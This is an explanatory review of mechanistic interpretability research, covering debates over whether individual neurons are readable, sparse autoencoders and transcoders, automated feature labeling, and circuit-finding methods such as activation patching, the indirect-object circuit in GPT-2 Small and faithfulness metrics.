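AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron. A harder test was to remove the neuron and substitute activations predicted from the description. In the high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

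*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) interprets neurons by their outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, whatever makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", a link that is not obvious from the inputs. An automated description based on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

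Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure addresses a narrower question than the 2020 one. The John neuron is polysemantic by the old definition because it responds to unrelated inputs, but it counts as clean here. This way of counting may be more useful for understanding how a neuron affects the answer, though predicting when the neuron will fire still requires knowing both contexts.

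### How far the numbers depend on the counting

Much the same applies to Cammarata's 90%. When poles are counted separately, a neuron with one clear job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean units. Such neurons may be common, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that their two signs respond to approximately perpendicular input directions. Later layers can tell the two cases apart by sign, but some would still call this superposition, because the toy model also stored unrelated features in pairs at opposite ends of one line.

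Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on the threshold for "one job", and mentions closely related idioms in two languages as a case that could be counted either way. Recursive generalization makes the judgement harder, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. The link from "iy" to "do it yourself" would look far-fetched to someone who had not watched the neuron develop. Independent raters who fixed their criteria in advance would help a good deal.

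A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata thinks that such weak activations usually add related meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, conclude that neurons are polysemantic over the whole range of their activations. They tested how well one can tell a unit's activating examples from those of other units. On their strongest activations, neurons did about as well as features from transcoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. On examples drawn from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse.

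These results are consistent with each other if weak activations hardly matter to the model, and Goodfire's 2.9% is the main evidence that they hardly matter. inneratom-ai (2026) examined that figure in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post with an accompanying paper. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

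The post extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense (rather than mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A share of 21.5% may count as sparse, but nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts.

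The router's behaviour could also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. They had not run this check on the model Goodfire used or tested the 90% estimate.

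That estimate is informal, and Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. In sets of neurons he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% show no arbitrary mixtures when they activate strongly, but he warns that these samples are small. *Media Monitor* reports some sharp reactions in October. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

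Potts's objection is somewhat weaker since the November papers, which contain real experiments. Hilton's is as strong as before, because his figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right. Someone could label 90% of neuron poles and still be far from understanding a computation that uses a few hundred thousand of them at once.

There is also direct evidence that a single neuron can have many meanings. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which a fixed number of MLP neurons fire on each pass. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.605 for an ordinary transformer with the same loss. The researchers then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. A dense layer trained to copy another network may not resemble one trained on text in the usual way. But the experiment provides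 a known set of units to compare the neurons against, which the studies of Qwen and Llama lack.

### What would be left of superposition

If Cammarata is right about MLP neurons, the mathematics of the toy model would still hold, since it describes what a network can do with sparse features. But there would be reason to doubt the claim that drove people away from studying neurons, which is that networks combine unrelated concepts arbitrarily and that nobody can study them without separating those concepts first. That claim already looks weak for InceptionV1.

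Even if every neuron were readable, neurons' outputs would still overlap in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to a stream with 5,376 dimensions. At most 5,376 of these vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so the rest must overlap with others. Later layers have to extract relevant information from the sum, and interference between weights would still make it hard to trace how they do so.

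Readable neurons could also coexist with features that have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on the target phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure was 20.1%. The original model may make little use of such specific features, since sparse sets of neurons, after a small learned correction, preserved its predictions better than transcoders did. But if it does use them, they exist only as combinations of neurons. Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations matter.

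Features and neurons may be closer than the dispute suggests. In 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features that closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. These features made up a small part of the dictionaries but around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. They found hardly any in the early layers of the Gemma model they examined most closely, so the case for reading neurons directly is weakest there.

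## Sparse dictionaries as a way to extract features

Before the recent return to neurons, most researchers who wanted features from a language model trained a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. The concepts aren't specified in advance, so the autoencoder can find features that no one had thought of, but also directions that the model doesn't use.

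### How the autoencoder works

Let x be one activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature in the dictionary, which usually has many more features than x has dimensions:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is the direction that feature i reads, and b_i is its bias. The decoder gives each feature a second direction, d_i, and adds these directions up in proportion to the activations:

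x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts the directions and biases to lower the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most activations to zero. The penalty includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

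As a small example, let x = (7, 5, 3, 1) and let the dictionary have six features with invented labels. Each feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same, every b_i is −0.5, and b_dec is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 8 | 7.5 |
| San Francisco | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Tourism | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 2 | 1.5 |
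| Cooking | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0 | 0 |
| Tax law | (0, 0, −1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Chess | (0, 0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder adds 7.5, 3.5 and 1.5 times the first three directions and gets (6.25, 4.75, 2.75, 1.25). The autoencoder has turned four numbers with no obvious meaning into three labeled features, but its copy of x is slightly off. With λ = 1, the loss is 13.25, of which 0.75 comes from the error and 12.5 from the penalty. Biases of zero would reproduce x exactly, but the activations would then add up to 14, which would raise the loss to 14. The penalty therefore makes the activations too small even for features that the autoencoder has identified correctly. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

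### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output. The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where x is the layer's input and ŷ is the decoder's sum. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation rather than describing its state at one point, as a sparse autoencoder does.

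This difference matters for circuits. Suppose we use sparse autoencoders to find feature A in an early layer and feature B in a later one. A affects B partly through the MLP neurons between them. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its whole input, so A's effect on B depends on what else is active.

Transcoder features take the place of those neurons. Feature A adds its direction d_A to the residual stream, and feature B reads the stream along e_B. Ignoring normalisation, A's direct contribution to B's input at the same token position is A's activation times d_A · e_B. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, A contributes 2. The dot product is the same on every prompt, which is why Ameisen and colleagues chose transcoders over sparse autoencoders. They used a variant whose features can write to several layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*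 (2025) argues that transcoder features are also easier to interpret.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They had first tried to avoid superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at once, but those neurons were still polysemantic.

A toy model with one neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, shows why. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though no feature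 directions overlap.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They chose not to use more powerful algorithms for the same problem because they worried that these might recover information the model could not access.

Most of the analysis concerned a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This share was 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest. The neuron that correlated best with this feature responded to a mixture of other languages. To assess features more broadly, one researcher scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

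The autoencoder is trained only on the MLP activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. A feature's effect on the output is therefore a fairly independent check on its label. The Arabic feature passed this check because it raised the logits of Arabic characters, and removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Claude 3 Opus rated, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a feature matched the feature's description. For four features that the researchers had picked as easy to interpret,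 the text matched well when activation was strong and less well when it was weak. Randomly chosen features also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons.

The best-known results came from steering, or holding a feature at an artificial value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. A more informative example is a feature for errors in code. It fired on division by zero and on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

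These effects fit the labels well, and the researchers had assigned the labels without looking at the effects. But the values were far outside the normal range, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what the features do at ordinary strength.

### How a language model labels features

Nobody can read millions of features one by one, so researchers have language models label them. A model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. A model then receives only the description and new text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bricken and colleagues collected 540 predictions per feature and sampled text from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept when only their strongest activations are examined. They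 also tested whether a description predicts which tokens the feature promotes. Accuracy on this test averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so tests that need less are now common. In "detection", a model picks out the passages on which the feature fires. In "fuzzing", it gets passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens.

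Measuring whether a feature fires on all the text that fits its description is much harder. For example, the Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", but a different feature did. Templeton and colleagues found no rigorous way to measure this at scale, partly because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce.

Averaging scores across features can also mislead. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an extreme case in which nearly every feature in a dictionary represents one particular word pair, and a small group of unreadable features does all the real reconstruction. Such a dictionary would get an excellent average score, so they recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

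### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature often becomes several narrower ones, an effect they call feature splitting. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature in the smallest of three dictionaries became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

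The base64 case shows that splitting can be informative, since nobody had looked for that third feature, but splitting is a nuisance when studying circuits. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and the features in larger dictionaries were less general. An explanation of how the model comes to say "during" therefore has to use different features on different prompts, or rely on someone to group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues usually grouped them, and they acknowledge that this probably loses information.

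Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing on some of its own cases because more specific features fire on them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages such gaps. Suppose "US city" and "New York" are perpendicular directions of length one, each with activation 1. Representing them with two separate features gives a penalty of 2. A single "New York" feature that points along the sum of the two directions reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The label "US cities" would still look right on most examples, and someone who used the feature as a detector might not discover the gap until it caused an error.

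Dictionaries also leave part of the activation unexplained. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction increased the loss 21% as much as removing the layer did. The largest dictionary reduced this to 5.5%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report that the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

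Some of the gap comes from rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. About 65% of the 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so getting a billion working features may require a dictionary with more than a billion in total. However, several broad features can together identify a specific thing that has no feature of its own. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

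### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A dictionary could score well only because text is structured, whatever the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed a trained model random vectors in place of its token embeddings, with new vectors each time a token appeared. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

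The control scored near chance, as expected. In many settings, however, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

The features differed between trained and random networks. One from an untrained network fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can recover it. Such a feature is easy to label, so it gets a high score. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but not random ones, and only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched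 their descriptions.

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They also got many single-word features, and they could not make sense of the others. Heap and colleagues add that the usual scores can fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones, so a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. They don't claim that dictionaries from trained models contain nothing more than those from random ones.

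A related check restricts the dictionary and leaves the model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Shi et al., 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of scores by testing the features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. If a dictionary contains the concepts a model uses, then a detector built from a few of the dictionary's features should not rely on accidental patterns in the training data and should work well on unfamiliar inputs.

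The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals, and some harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

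The linear probe scored 1.0 on training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training set. Detectors that combined about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they were clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

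The features did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful from the harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, reached a similar result across many datasets. Detectors built on features occasionally performed best, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets. The DeepMind team cited this and other failures when it lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research.

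### What defenders of dictionaries answered

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested something else, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe. That would also require harmful intent, as the people who labelled the prompts understood it, to be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Another commenter argued similarly that the model may have a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly matches the human concept of harmful intent. A dictionary that found this concept would be correct but would still do worse than the probe. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

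The objection is a good one, and Smith and colleagues list the same possibility among their explanations. But it doesn't account for the information missing from the reconstruction. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had not relied on this experiment alone, and that if the method were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

Marks prefers tests in which people use their understanding of the features. In earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier that had learned to rely on gender and switched off the features they judged to be about gender. They needed no examples labelled by gender, which most other methods would require. But he reports that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

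By the end of the exchange, both sides described sparse autoencoders as a way to group activations and suggest hypotheses, and neither expected them to reveal the model's true list of concepts. Marks had never counted on such a list, but he accepted that people who did should lower their expectations.

Other researchers have tried to fix the dictionaries. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the features form nested groups, and training requires each group to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. A general feature for US cities in the smallest group has to cover New York, because the specific New York feature isn't available there. This should reduce absorption and keep both broad and narrow features. Smith and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic, called the method an optimistic sign and said it seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption. Ameisen and colleagues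 also expect to need some kind of hierarchy. However, the researcher still chooses the group sizes, so a Matryoshka dictionary will have levels whether or not the model organises its concepts that way.

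## Finding a circuit by intervening on model components

The parts of a circuit can be features from a trained dictionary or the components that engineers built into the model, mainly its attention heads and MLP layers. A head may have no simple label, but using heads requires no training of a second network and leaves no reconstruction error. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. To find out which of these 144 heads produce a behaviour, researchers change the heads' outputs while the model runs and see how the answer changes.

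### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment is activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. For example, GPT-2 Small should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher first runs the model on the same sentence with other names and stores the output of every attention head, then runs the original sentence but overwrites one head's output with the stored version. If "Mary" loses much of its lead over "John", the head carried information about the names that the answer depends on. The researcher can also copy outputs from the original run into the run with other names to see which heads restore the original answer.

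Ablation uses the same kind of overwriting, and its effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose a head writes the values 4, 5 and 6 along some direction on three prompts. Zero ablation replaces each value with 0, and mean ablation replaces each with the average, 5. Resample ablation replaces the value on one prompt with the value from another, such as 4 in place of 6. If a later layer relies on this head always supplying about 5, zero ablation would disrupt that layer even if the head carried no information relevant to the task. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between prompts.

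The comparison prompts therefore determine what an ablation removes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the information that a name should come next, but removes which names the sentence contained and the fact that one of them appeared twice.

### The indirect-object circuit

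Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

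Their explanation contains 26 heads in seven groups. Each head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also pass on the position of the first "John" |
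| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the name movers if someone removes them |

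Most of these heads work together to find the names, exclude the one that appears twice and output the one that remains. The negative name movers work against this, and Wang and colleagues speculate that doing so makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the heads. Ordinary activation patching affects everything that comes after the patched head, so it can't show whether the head influences the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates the direct link from a sender head to a receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final state of the residual stream.

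1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with other names, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the other version and every other head held at its original output. Record the value that the receiver gets.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, set the receiver to the recorded value, and let the model recompute everything after it.

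Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first identified the three name movers, which put 59% of their attention on the right name on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Next, they looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). In a third round, they found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads that feed the S-inhibition heads' values.

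The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the word "John", or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in outputs from prompts where one was intact and the other was reversed or random. Both signals affected the logit difference, but position had the larger effect. The difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the word signal, where an intact signal counts as 1 and a reversed one as −1. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

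In this circuit, later heads use the output of an induction head at the second "John" as a pointer to the first "John". This was a surprise because, according to the earlier account, that induction head should help predict "went". A researcher who knows what a head does on repeated text therefore still has to check what it does on other text.

The account also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues kept intact throughout. It uses the 26 heads to explain how information about the names moves between positions, but the model needs the MLP layers as well. Although removing any one MLP layer other than the first did little harm, removing all except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

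If the model excludes whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

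To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran it alone, with mean ablation for every head outside it. Let F(C) be the average logit difference of the circuit C, and F(M) that of the full model M. C \ K means the circuit without the heads in the set K. They proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
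- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The completeness gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but an automatic search for bad cases found sets with gaps of up to 3.09.

In the minimality test, every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Each head is tested after removing a set K of other heads, because similar heads can compensate for each other's removal. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.92, and removing head 7.9 as well lowered it to 0.24, a drop of 0.68, or 19% of the full model's value. The weakest heads barely reached 1%, so the test shows that they have some effect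 but not that they matter much.

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model to explain why several criteria are needed. The model contains two identical circuits, A and B, either of which can perform the task alone. Its logit difference is 3 if at least one circuit is intact and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes, it scores 3 like the model | No, because without A the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3 | Yes |
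| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes, because every part of A matters once B is gone, and vice versa |
| The whole model, including unrelated parts | Yes | Yes | No |

Later researchers often use a normalised version of faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full network, ∅ is the empty circuit (the network with everything ablated), and m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full network. A circuit can score above 1, for example because it lacks heads that make the right answer less likely.

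Wang and colleagues' circuit has m(N) = 3.56 and m(C) = 3.10. If the empty circuit's output favored neither name, m(∅) would be 0 and f would be 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. If the replacement values instead came from a prompt where "John" is the right answer, the empty circuit's output would favor "John", perhaps with m(∅) = −3.56. With the other two values unchanged, f would be 6.66 / 7.12 = 0.94. Scores from experiments with different ablations are therefore hard to compare.

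### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest direct effect on the answer. Other heads that had contributed little before the removal now wrote the right name, and the negative name movers pushed against it less. One of them, 10.7, even began to support it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but did not test this.

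Because of self-repair, someone who ablated the name movers and looked only at the answer might wrongly conclude that they hardly matter. Self-repair also allows a faithful circuit to be badly incomplete. Wang and colleagues showed this with a 13-head circuit without backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both the model and the small circuit, the model did much better than the circuit. The small circuit's small gap may also be partly luck, because leaving out heads that lower the correct answer's logit can offset leaving out heads that raise it.

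Adding the backup heads did not fully solve the problem. On the hardest test, which used the automatic search, the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the 13-head one. One of the sets the search found consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret such mixtures. The model's response to damage evidently involves parts or interactions they had not identified.

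### Automatic search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and a list of heads doesn't specify which connections between them matter. Because every component can read what all earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections, or edges, between its heads, MLP layers, input and output. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, tests these edges one at a time, starting from the output. It replaces the value on each edge with the value from an altered prompt, and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. In *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), ACDC needed 11,918 runs of the model to find a 211-edge circuit for the indirect-object task.

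Attribution patching replaces most of those runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × slope

The slope, or gradient, is how fast the performance measure changes with the value at its original setting. The procedure that computes gradients during training gives all the slopes at once, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of edges. But the estimate assumes the slope stays constant. Suppose a value a affects the output through ReLU(a − 3), and patching changes a from 2 to 5. The output rises by 2, but the slope at a = 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points, the average slope is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

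Sam Marks and his colleagues used integrated gradients to build sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are sparse autoencoder features instead of whole attention heads. These features are easier for people to label. However, a circuit made only of features leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so it may reproduce the model's behavior poorly even if every label is right.

Khadka compared ACDC and attribution with a third method, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to prune edges. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, measured on the whole distribution of next tokens rather than just two names. Khadka scored the edges for attribution in two ways, and the table shows the better result for each behaviour.

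| Behaviour in GPT-2 Small | ACDC | Attribution with integrated gradients | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Completing "from 1812 to 18" with a later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached (0.72 with 113) | 3,000 | Not reached (0.89 with 650) |

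ACDC found the smallest circuits for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka tried, using roughly 3,400 to 20,000 runs for each. Attribution needed by far the fewest runs but did badly where many edges contribute to the behaviour. The agent used about 2,500 runs per behaviour, not counting about 600,000 to train it and about 40,000 to adapt it to each new behaviour. Its advantage is that one trained agent can be reused on behaviours it has never seen. On capitals, only attribution reached the target, with one of its two scoring methods, and it needed all 3,000 edges it could choose from. Recalling a fact in this model may therefore depend on more than a small set of edges.

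Attribution patching also has a limitation that better slopes can't fix, because it scores each edge as if it were the only one changed. If two heads can replace each other, changing either one alone has no effect, so both may get a score near zero even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the evaluation of the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the procedure. The original score was 87%.

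| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement values | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |
| Test only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |

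Ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model, and it gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such a score would have made Wang's team less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average before dividing. If we divide first, the circuit recovers 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, which averages to 137.5%. The real circuit also matches the model on average but fails to match it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

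Miller and colleagues argue that a model has no single true circuit that some procedures measure better than others. They use Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, so that researchers know exactly what the model does. One such model computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The edge looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the positions with identical ones and so changes nothing, but essential under zero ablation, which deletes them and makes the model fail.

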